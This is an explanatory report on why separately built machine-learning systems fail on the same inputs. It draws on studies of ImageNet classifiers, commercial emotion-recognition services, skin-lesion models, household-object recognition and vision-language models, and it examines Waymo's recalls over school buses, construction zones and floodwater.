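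They then sorted the 50,000 validation images by how many of 13 such networks got each one right. All 13 were right on 48.2 percent of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3 percent, or about 7,000 images. The networks averaged 69 percent accuracy. If their errors had been independent and the images equally difficult, all 13 would have been right on less than 1 percent of the images, and there would probably have been no images on which all 13 were wrong.

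The pattern held for 11 models that Meding and colleagues picked to be as different as possible, among them CLIP, a heavily compressed network and one trained on pictures with altered textures. They classed 46.0 percent of the images as "trivial", meaning that at least 10 of the 11 models got them right, and 11.5 percent as "impossible", meaning that at least 10 got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5 percent could reveal much difference between the models. Wrong labels in ImageNet explained only a small part of the impossible group.

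When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set and recalculated kappa, it dropped sharply, to nearly zero for many pairs of models. They concluded that the high agreement had come from the images and had hidden real differences between the models. This is probably mostly right, but removing images on which nearly all models agree is bound to lower the measured agreement somewhat. Meding and colleagues reply that any two models could still have agreed or disagreed on the remaining images. That is true, but it leaves open how much of the drop comes from the selection.

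Impossible images matter most to someone choosing a backup, because switching among the 11 models would hardly ever help with them. A comparison that leaves them out may be a good way to study how models differ, but it discards most of the cases in which every system fails. Difficulty is partly visible, since people shown one trivial and one impossible image could tell which was which 81 percent of the time. In the other cases they could not, so an impossible image is not necessarily a bad photograph. Some of those images may show things that the training photographs lacked, and a model with different training might recognize them.

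Earlier measurements that Meding and colleagues cite offer little evidence that unfamiliar images separate the models better. On three sets of out-of-distribution images, the kappa between networks was 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67, not much below its value on ordinary images.

### How much should the baseline explain?

If some images are hard, one could argue that the baseline should account for their difficulty, and that only agreement beyond that baseline counts as correlation. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examine what follows from that choice in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their data come mainly from language models answering multiple-choice questions, but the reasoning applies to any system whose answers are right or wrong.

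They call the baseline a null model, meaning an account of how often systems would agree if nothing but the factors it names connected them. The simplest one contains only each system's overall accuracy, which gives the same expected agreement as kappa uses. A richer one comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring tests:

P(system j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + bᵢ)

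Here θⱼ is the system's ability, bᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. Φ turns its input into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these parameters from the data, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and checked whether the differences were correlated across systems.

The comparison covered 72 models on 14,042 questions and 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. The models looked strongly correlated under a null model that left out question difficulty. When the null model included difficulty, the correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

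This does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee. The richer null model counts the variance of item difficulty as part of the baseline instead of the excess. The same thing would happen in the worked example if an analyst knew which images showed the new pattern. The analyst would expect the systems to fail together on 4 percent of those images and 0.01 percent of the others. The results would match, and the analyst could report that the failures were independent, although the overall joint failure rate would still be 1.21 percent.

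There is no natural place to stop adding such explanations. Jo and colleagues prove that some null model can account for any set of results without leaving any correlation. For each item, this model assigns a predicted probability of 1 to every system that was right and 0 to every system that was wrong, so its predictions match the results exactly. Such a model is useless, but it shows that the data alone can't determine how much agreement to explain away.

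Their other experiment points in the opposite direction. When they fitted the full null model to OpenAI's models alone, almost no correlation remained, although these models probably share much of their design and training. This happened because the method estimates how hard each question is from the same models it is testing. If every model in a group fails on a question because they all lack the same knowledge, the method attributes the failures entirely to the question's difficulty. When Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared.

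They got the same result with 57 small models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees to make a prediction. The random forests seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, but their correlation emerged as the researchers added other types of models, and finally artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. Shared failures are therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared have them.

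Jo and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the 72 models have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them, or are all so alike that the data cannot show it. They were more confident about the larger set. A more detailed fit divided those models into two clusters that corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to any type of question, and the researchers took this as a sign of real monoculture.

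The impossible images of ImageNet are open to the same doubt. Most of the 11 models had learned from ImageNet's own training photographs, so an image they failed on could be hard in itself or could show something those photographs lacked. Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts include varied systems, decide on theoretical grounds what the null model may explain, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable null models. When an analyst is looking for unanticipated common patterns, it is fairly clear that the null model can account for blur and darkness but not for rain capes, since it would then explain away the kind of pattern the analyst hopes to find.

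### What a safety engineer needs to know

A safety engineer might object that it doesn't matter why systems fail together. An accident happens when every system is wrong, and the joint failure rate is the same whatever explains it. Knight and Leveson held a similar view, that in operation it makes no difference why programs fail on the same input.

The engineer is right about particular systems and a particular mix of images. One can count joint failures without a null model. The choice of null model determines how surprising the joint failure rate is, but the harm depends on the rate itself. If two systems in a car both miss 4 percent of pedestrians in rain capes, those pedestrians are in just as much danger even if the systems' failures are independent among pedestrians in capes.

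The objection is weaker when the engineer has to predict future failure rates. A joint failure rate holds only for the mix of images it was measured on. In the table above, the same two systems fail together on 0.01 percent of images or on 4 percent, depending only on how common the pattern is. An engineer can work out the rate for a wet autumn from separate rates for people with and without capes, but not from the overall rate for a dry summer.

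To choose a remedy, the engineer also needs to know why both systems fail, because different causes could produce the same 1.21 percent. If the pictures are too dark, a better camera or a lamp may help, but another company's software probably won't. If neither system has learned what a rain cape looks like, more training images could solve the problem, and so might a backup system with different training.

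Even a plain failure rate takes many tests to measure when the systems rarely fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 inputs, and about 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. The same calculation applies to a pair of systems if a failure means that both are wrong. Frames from one video provide much less evidence than the same number of separate scenes, because they show nearly the same thing.

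The useful record shows, for each kind of image, how many each system got wrong and how many they all got wrong. An outsider can compile it without seeing any code, by sending the same images to several companies' products. Testing the systems together takes more work than measuring two error rates separately and multiplying them, which is why the second method is tempting. Eckhardt and Lee's formula doesn't avoid that work, because it requires the difficulty of each image and gives an average over all the pairs of systems a development process could produce, while a buyer owns one particular pair.

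## Do separately built commercial systems fail on the same images?

For an audit called HAPI, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues tested commercial image, speech and text services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ every year from 2020 to 2022, recording how different companies' services answered the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used these records to count how often all the services for a task were wrong at once. They call this systemic failure, another name for joint failure.

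### Three services that name emotions

The image task was to name the emotion on a face, choosing from seven answers. The audit tested commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Face++ on four standard photo collections. The table shows the results beside the independence baseline.

| Collection | Photographs | Error rates of the three services | Baseline | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
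| RAF-DB | 15,300 | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| AffectNet | 287,400 | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| ExpW | 31,500 | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| FER+ | 6,400 | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

All three services were wrong on the same image four to six times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On RAF-DB, they all failed on about 2,300 photographs, compared with fewer than 600 expected under independence. On three of the four collections, the other two services also failed on more than half of the images that the best service got wrong.

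When the best service made a mistake on RAF-DB, both of the others were also wrong 54 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected if the services' errors were independent. The figure was 67 percent on ExpW and 42 percent on FER+. A customer who tried both alternatives on RAF-DB would therefore have received at least one right answer for 46 percent of the best service's mistakes, but would not have known which service to believe.

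Toups and colleagues found the same excess of joint failures in all eleven collections they examined, including those for speech and text. They left three other tasks out of the audit because those tasks had answers more complicated than a single label.

These results come about as close as any published evidence to a test of separately built commercial products. But the companies disclose little about how they built them, so Toups and colleagues could not check whether the services shared training photographs or components. The test photographs were also ordinary ones, without a new and common sight like the masks of 2020. The results show that rival products fail together on standard test images, but the overlap could be larger or smaller for a common sight that the developers did not anticipate.

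### Hard photographs or disputed labels?

Toups and colleagues doubt that the three services failed together only because some faces are hard to read. They picked random FER+ photographs that all three services had got wrong, labeled them without trouble, and concluded that these were not inherently harder than the photographs the services got right.

FER+ offers a better check than a few examples. Ten people labeled each of its photographs, and the majority decided the official answer. The more these people disagreed, the more often all three services failed. But the services also failed together more often than the baseline on photographs where all ten people agreed, so ambiguity explains part of the overlap. It's hard to say how much, because the difference between the observed rate and the baseline was largest where people disagreed most, but the ratio was largest where they disagreed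 least.

Bad labels can create joint failures even between systems that have nothing in common. The labels here are open to question because some psychologists dispute that facial movements reliably reveal what a person feels, and Toups and colleagues acknowledge that the task has attracted extensive criticism. If most annotators call a surprised person afraid, three services that correctly answer "surprise" will all count as wrong.

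If the three services failed independently on correctly labeled photographs, about 14 percent of RAF-DB's labels would have to be wrong to produce a joint failure rate of 15.2 percent. That error rate would be surprising for labels of objects such as cats and bicycles, but less so for labels of emotions. The photographs with unanimous labels suggest that careless labeling is not the only cause of the joint failures, although ten people can agree about an expression and still be wrong about the feeling behind it.

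Toups and colleagues also calculated how much the inputs would have to vary in difficulty for that alone to explain the results. They divided each collection into hard and easy inputs and assumed that the services failed independently within each group. For most collections, the best fit had 20 to 30 percent of the inputs as hard, with error rates two to five times the average.

The RAF-DB numbers fit if the services err independently within two groups of photographs, at rates of 71, 86 and 97 percent on the hardest quarter and 14, 17 and 19 percent on the rest. All three would then be wrong on 15.1 percent of photographs, almost exactly the observed rate. Explaining the overlap this way requires a large group of photographs on which even the best service is usually wrong. A differently trained service might not find them hard, and Toups and colleagues kept independence as their baseline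 partly because difficulty depends on the person or model classifying the image.

### Who gained when a service improved

Because the audit repeated its tests each year, Toups and colleagues could see which mistakes the companies fixed. Whenever a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, they checked how the other two services had done on the inputs that service used to get wrong.

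Across images, speech and text, 27 percent of the mistakes a service could have corrected were on inputs that both of the other services had also got wrong. Only about 10 percent of the mistakes it did correct were on such inputs. Services improved mostly on inputs that at least one rival could already handle, and the pattern held when the researchers changed the threshold for what counted as an improvement.

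The most detailed example comes from text. Amazon's sentiment service, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, made 303 fewer mistakes in 2021 than in 2020 on a collection of 12,000 Chinese texts, reducing its error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The new version correctly classified 78 texts that all three services had previously got wrong, but it misclassified 78 others that the other two services were already getting wrong, so the number of joint failures did not change. Services that got worse from one year to the next did so disproportionately on inputs that their rivals already failed.

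This is partly to be expected, because an input that two other services already recognize is probably an easy one that a slightly better system will get right first. So the result doesn't show that companies neglect shared failures, and a company that can't see its rivals' answers could hardly know which failures are shared. But customers whose inputs every product gets wrong can't count on ordinary progress to help them soon, and an average error rate that falls every year would hide this.

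### Skin photographs checked by biopsy

The labels of medical images avoid this dispute because laboratory tests can settle them. Toups and colleagues repeated their analysis on 656 photographs of skin lesions from the Diverse Dermatology Images collection, in which a biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. They compared two models with two board-certified dermatologists. One model, ModelDerm, is publicly available as a service, and the other, DeepDerm, comes from academic research. Neither had trained on any of the photographs.

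The models were wrong on the same photographs more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. So were the doctors, and their errors overlapped more than the models' did. The two doctors were both wrong on 155 photographs, or 24 percent. Their error rates averaged about 35 percent, so if their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on at most 12 percent. A second doctor can therefore also repeat the first one's mistake.

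How often the models were right or wrong together varied with the skin tone in the photographs, but for the doctors it did not vary significantly. On the lightest skin, the models' joint failure rate was 1.5 percentage points below the baseline, and on the darkest skin it was 8.2 points above. The models were also more likely to be right together on dark skin.

Toups and colleagues calculated this excess over the baseline separately for each skin tone, so the models' lower accuracy on dark skin does not by itself explain it. Poor photography is also an unlikely explanation, because another group of dermatologists had rated the pictures, discarded the bad ones, and found no significant difference in quality between skin tones. If the models had seen too little dark skin in training, this result is the study's closest example of models failing together on a common sight they were not trained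 for.

On photographs that both doctors got right, the two models' results matched the independence baseline. On those that both doctors got wrong, the models were more often wrong together but also more often right together, which surprised the researchers. They speculate that these pictures contain too few clues, so both models rely on the same narrow set of features. Alternatively, both models may lean toward the same answer when unsure. If both tend to answer "benign", for example, they will be wrong together on malignant lesions and right together on benign ones.

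When there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always agree, so a clinic that took agreement as a sign that the models were right would miss every joint failure. But two models and 656 photographs, divided among three groups of skin tones, are a small basis for a general claim. Toups and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the comparison with the doctors.

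### Household objects in 54 countries

Household objects provide a more direct test of how recognition systems handle sights that are common in the world but scarce in training data. Soap and toothbrushes are ordinary everywhere, but they may look different in a poor home in Nepal than in a rich one in the United States. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well recognition systems cope with such differences.

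The researchers used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. After removing abstract categories such as "most loved item", they had 20,455 photographs in 117 categories. They sent these to the cloud services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM offered in February 2019. They also tested a sixth system, a neural network trained on Tencent's public image collection. Each system gave its five most likely labels for a photograph, and human annotators judged whether any of them matched the photograph's official label.

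All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was also 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy ranged from around 60 percent in some countries to around 90 percent in others. The researchers worked at Facebook, whose own recognition system had similar results by country.

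Income and country are hard to separate because poor families in the collection mostly live in poor countries. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so country was not the only cause of the differences in accuracy.

After looking through examples, DeVries and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Some objects, such as dish soap, look different from one country to another. Others look familiar but appear in an unexpected setting, as a toothbrush does in a home without a bathroom. Both would be a problem for a system trained mainly on photographs from richer places, where most of the photographs in the standard public collections came from.

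Some of the gap may come from Dollar Street's labels, which in a few categories describe what an object is used for. The researchers note that pictures labeled "refrigerator" from poorer homes may show pots and pans used to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabels the collection, gives the example of a straw mat labeled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has identified the object correctly but may be marked wrong. If such labels are mainly on pictures from poorer homes, they could make the systems look worse on those homes than they are. The annotators could see the photograph, which may have made them more lenient, but they all lived in the United States.

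DeVries and colleagues had the systems' answers they needed to check whether all six failed on the same photographs, but they published only accuracies. Those leave the overlap as uncertain as NIST's totals did for masked travelers. If each system is right on 60 percent of a country's photographs, all six could be wrong together on anywhere from none to 40 percent of them.

The overlap differed between two of the published photographs. For a picture of soap, all six systems gave "food" as their first label. Microsoft's service added cheese and bread, and IBM's suggested turmeric. Switching products would have produced the same wrong first label. For a picture of spices, the Microsoft and Amazon services suggested beer, while IBM's service and the Tencent-trained network suggested condiments, so switching could have helped. Because the researchers chose these pictures as illustrations, we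 can't tell from them which situation is more common.

### Current vision-language models

Many newer products use vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, examined overlap in failures among 14 models that also accept sound. They used 273 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by text, sound, and a picture or video. They damaged this material, for instance by deleting words or adding visual noise, but kept the questions and official answers the same.

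They measured overlap with the Jaccard index. For two models, this is

overlap = questions both got wrong ÷ questions at least one got wrong

The overlap score is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if they share no failures. It averaged 0.17 across all 91 pairs of models on undamaged material. The average rose to 0.42 under the most harmful combination of text and image damage, which deleted some of the words and added heavy noise to the pictures. It reached 0.49 when the researchers also damaged the sound.

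Some of this rise is expected, because models that make more mistakes will share more of them by chance. Two independent models with the same error rate p would have an overlap of roughly p ÷ (2 − p). The models were wrong 26 percent of the time on average on undamaged material, which gives an expected overlap of 0.15. They were wrong about 34 percent of the time when both text and images were damaged, which gives 0.21. The observed overlap of 0.42 is twice that, so chance alone does not explain it.

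The starting value of 0.17 is doubtful, however. Kang and colleagues report 95 undamaged questions that at least one model missed, including 44 that exactly one model missed and 17 that ten or more missed. Those counts allow at most 588 wrong answers across the 14 models, but the accuracies in the same paper imply about 1,000, so at least one set of figures is wrong. The counts for damaged material are consistent with the accuracies, so the comparison between 0.42 and chance is more reliable than the reported rise.

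Under the text-and-image damage, at least ten of the 14 models failed on 103 of the 273 questions. Some of those questions may no longer have had a fair answer. If noise hides the object needed to answer a question, every model will fail for the same reason. When annotators checked a sample, they found the official answer still defensible for 88.5 percent, and people answered 80 percent correctly, down from 97 percent on undamaged material. But unfair questions don't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the models lost 12 percentage points even on questions whose official answer still held, while people lost about 3.

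Many of the 14 models are also related. Six are versions of Google's Gemini and four belong to the Qwen family, so 21 of the 91 pairs compare models from the same family. Kang and colleagues do not give a separate figure for pairs from different companies, which a buyer looking for a backup would want. Random noise and missing words are also artificial, whereas a rain cape or an unfamiliar stove does not make the picture any less clear.

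*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on language tests, when two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if the models were more accurate overall. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. It is uncertain whether the same holds for pictures. If it does, buyers choosing among the most accurate products would see fewer mistakes overall, but disagreement between those products would give them less warning of the mistakes that remain.

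*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a measure for predicting how well a model will handle unfamiliar images, includes results on 1,600 natural photographs from Dollar Street. The models that scored best on this measure were more accurate for all income groups, but they gained more on photographs from richer homes. Newer designs have therefore not closed the gap that DeVries and colleagues found in 2019. Like theirs, these results are accuracies, so they don't show whether different models fail on the same photographs from poorer homes.

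## What happens when a whole fleet runs the same software?

Copies of the same program are almost certain to fail on the same images, while rival products may not. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most detailed public record of such failures. Its fleet had grown to about 4,500 cars by November 2026, each running one of two generations of its driving software. US law requires the company to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports.

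### Why copies repeat an error

Because copies normally give the same answer to the same input, Eckhardt and Lee's item difficulty is either 0 or 1 for any exact set of sensor readings. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so

P(both fail) = E[d(x)²] = E[d(x)] = P(one fails)

and a second copy gives no protection.

In traffic, however, two cars never receive identical readings. The angle, light and timing differ, and a passing van may block one car's view. When a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in 2025, the company said the car could not see the bus's flashing lights and stop sign from its angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* A car on the other side of the bus might have detected them. Cars may also run different software versions while an update is spreading, and some driving software uses random samples to estimate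 what other road users will do.

A fleet usually shares its maps, though they can vary too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines the 672 affected vehicles by their software and map versions, so an outdated map can be part of a shared fault.

It therefore makes more sense to measure difficulty by scene than by image. Suppose 80 percent of cars would fail at a certain roadblock, allowing for ordinary differences in angle, light and timing. Two cars passing it would both fail 64 percent of the time. We can't estimate the failure rate for real scenes from Waymo's recall reports, because they include the number of cars that failed but not the number that passed the same spot safely.

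Cars can also get stuck together when only a few make an error and block the rest. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes a dozen or more taxis that piled up in a cul-de-sac after residents put up a sign to slow traffic. The sign may have confused all of them, or the first few may have blocked the rest.

### Recognition, prediction and planning

Driving software typically works in stages. Recognition finds and labels the things around the car, prediction estimates where they will move, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. A remote employee may help when the software can't resolve a situation. If a car identifies floodwater but still drives into it, the fault is in planning, and counting it as a recognition failure would overstate how often recognition fails.

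The table shows seven faults that led to recalls. For Waymo, a recall is mostly a public notice of a software change, because the company owns the cars and can update them wirelessly. The reports rarely name a stage, so the third column is a judgment based on what they describe.

| Sight | Cars recalled | Stage at fault | Correction across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, 2022–2024 | 1,212 | Recognition | Complete by late December 2024 |
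| Towed pickup, December 2023 | 444 | Prediction | Complete 32 days after the collisions |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | 3,067 | Prediction, then planning | Complete 56 days after the first known event |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | 3,791 | Planning | Driving limits the same day, final remedy pending in May |
| Freeway construction, April–May 2026 | 3,871 | Recognition, planning or both | Complete 79 days after the first event |
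| Closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear | Freeway driving stopped, remedy pending |
| Police hand signals, May 2026 | 4,488 | Probably planning | Complete about six months after the collision |

Waymo's crashes into gates and chains are the clearest recognition failure. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes. Such barriers are common, but it isn't known whether they were scarce in Waymo's training data.

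The towed pickup is the most direct example of copies of the same software repeating an error. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backward and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

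Waymo told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks were pointing in different directions. The second car in effect gave the software a second attempt, and it failed the same way. But Waymo considered this arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare, so the case provides little evidence about common sights.

### Cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

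Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past while the signals were still on. In one case in Austin, Texas, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a school district letter cited in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

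NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behavior to a software release dated August 20. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and drove the car on. The software had recognized the bus well enough to stop for it, but a faulty prediction then triggered the wrong plan.

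That may not be the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, but CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district alone had counted 20 by December 1. At least eight of those must have had a different cause, or one that Waymo had not established. Hidden lights, as in Waymo's account of the Atlanta incident, may explain some of them.

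### Floodwater and dark traffic lights

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the car but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It may have misjudged the depth. Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, and changed its maps.

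A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left traffic lights dark. BGR reports that a number of Waymo cars shut down and blocked traffic, but that isn't enough to tell whether recognition, planning or remote support failed. Waymo already knew about dark traffic lights, since it had released a video, described in Futurism's *Watch a Self-Driving Car Obey Police Hand Signals*, of a car following an officer's gestures at an intersection where the light was out.

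Remote support is a plausible weak point in such an event, because identical cars tend to request help at the same time. Suppose that 800 cars each need help once a day, and that 20 employees spend a minute on each request. If the requests are spread evenly, one arrives every 108 seconds and hardly any car waits. If a power cut makes all 800 cars request help at once, the last one waits about 40 minutes, probably in the middle of an intersection. Stopping to request help may be a sensible response for each car, but together the stopped cars block the streets. These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no reliable count of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

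### Closed freeways and police hand signals

Freeway construction is the closest match in Waymo's record to a common sight that a whole fleet gets wrong. The company extended freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, so its cars began to encounter construction zones regularly. On April 11, 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events occurred on April 19. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

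On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone, so recognition may have failed in all seven cases, some of them, or none. One passenger told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that his car sped up among construction signs and lights.

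Five incidents happened on one day in April, and seven on a later day. We would expect such clusters when many cars running the same software meet similar scenes. But Waymo's training images are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether ramp-closure signs were rare in them. The software may have had plenty of examples and still learned to recognize the signs poorly.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision on May 8, 2026. An officer directing traffic signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car news site AutoSpies describes this sequence in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car first obeyed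 the officer and then lost sight of them. Since the software had recognized the signal, the fault was probably that it did not keep following the order once the officer was out of view.

### Are these scenes "edge cases"?

Engineers call a situation an edge case if it is so unusual that nobody prepared the software for it. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote in a published letter to the developers of driverless cars, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" and called the inability to detect and respond to them a functional insufficiency. The letter doesn't name Waymo, but it covers some of the same behavior. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* lists failures to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

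Waymo points to its overall safety record, which it says shows 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (Entrepreneur, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). NPR reports that two independent analyses supported the company's earlier claim to be safer than human drivers.

Both sides can be right, partly because a sight can be rare for one driver and common for a fleet. Waymo provided more than half a million trips a week in the spring of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, the fleet passes about 50 such scenes a week. A person who makes two trips a day would pass one about every 14 years.

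An average can also hide a bad result in a small group of scenes. Suppose that emergency scenes account for 1 mile in every 1,000, and that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some long distance, whether at these scenes or elsewhere. Suppose that a driverless fleet would have 5 over the same distance elsewhere but 1,000 at emergency scenes. Its overall figure would be

0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 6.0

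In this invented example, the fleet has 94 percent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, even though it is ten times as dangerous as they are near an ambulance. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are that dangerous at emergency scenes, but the company's overall crash figure could not rule it out.

Many of the incidents that concern regulators don't appear in crash statistics. BGR describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in Austin. Such a delay could lead to a death even if the car hits nothing. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed freeway lanes.

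The regulator has the better case on how common these sights are. Waymo's own reports list 13 construction-zone events in just over five weeks that spring. Hand signals are common too. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police officers often direct traffic after a power cut or a big event. None of this contradicts the evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes overall.

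### One correction for every car

Waymo can correct its whole fleet at once, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. Waymo (2024) reported that its taxi service continued without interruption while it updated its cars after the collisions with the towed pickup. It had also corrected the fault with gates and chains in every car months before it filed the recall. Few owners of ordinary cars get a repair that quickly, because they have to take the car to a dealer.

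But updates can spread faults in the same way. The August 2025 release gave thousands of cars the school bus fault. Waymo released it in stages, but the first known event came on September 22, after most of the fleet had the new version. A staged release can reveal a fault only if the first few cars encounter the relevant sight often enough and someone notices. Waymo began to install the correction 44 days after the September 22 event. NHTSA reported that the fleet drove 2 million miles a week in 2025, and at that rate the cars would have driven more than 12 million miles in those 44 days.

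The school bus correction also fell short. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the correction had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But in November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction was complete. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, from The Straits Times, reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March 2026.

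The correction may have lowered the rate of incidents per encounter with a school bus, even though the total was higher afterward. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the correction and the new inquiry, and the fleet grew during that year. Without a count of encounters, nobody can tell whether the rate fell, or by how much.

The freeway correction failed more visibly. By June 29, 2026, all the affected cars had software that was supposed to recognize construction zones better and slow down in them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. The flood restrictions also failed to keep every car out of water. A car was stranded in floodwater in Atlanta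 for nearly an hour, according to Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway*, and several more got stuck in the San Francisco storm that November.

One likely reason is that a single situation can take many forms. A sign on a ramp marked a closed freeway in Phoenix, and a row of cones marked one in the Bay Area. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. An update based on the first two forms may not help with the third, and if it doesn't, every car in the fleet still has the fault. Waymo responded by stopping freeway driving nationwide. This doesn't require the cars to recognize the next form, but it takes freeway service away from passengers in every city at once.

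## Why do models built by different teams miss the same things?

Cars in a fleet repeat each other's errors because they run the same software, but models built by different teams also fail together. Competing commercial emotion-recognition services were all wrong on the same photographs four to six times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Models from different teams may have been trained on data with the same gaps, or share a component. They may rely on the same kinds of clue because they learn in similar ways. Models that combine vision with language may answer from learned facts about the world and overlook what the picture shows. A single failure can have several of these causes.

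### Collections with the same gaps

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often that concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, mostly objects such as a goldfish but also activities such as brushing teeth, and counted how often each appeared in the collections of captioned pictures used to train ten CLIP models. A picture counted only if its caption contained the word for the concept and a separate program also found the concept in the picture.

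For every model design and every collection, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training pairs that show the concept, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. Each tenfold increase in n adds b percentage points.

Suppose a and b are both 10. A model trained on 100 examples of something then recognizes it 30 percent of the time, one trained on 1,000 examples 40 percent, and one trained on 10,000 examples 50 percent. Going from 30 to 40 percent takes 900 more examples, and going from 40 to 50 percent takes 9,000 more.

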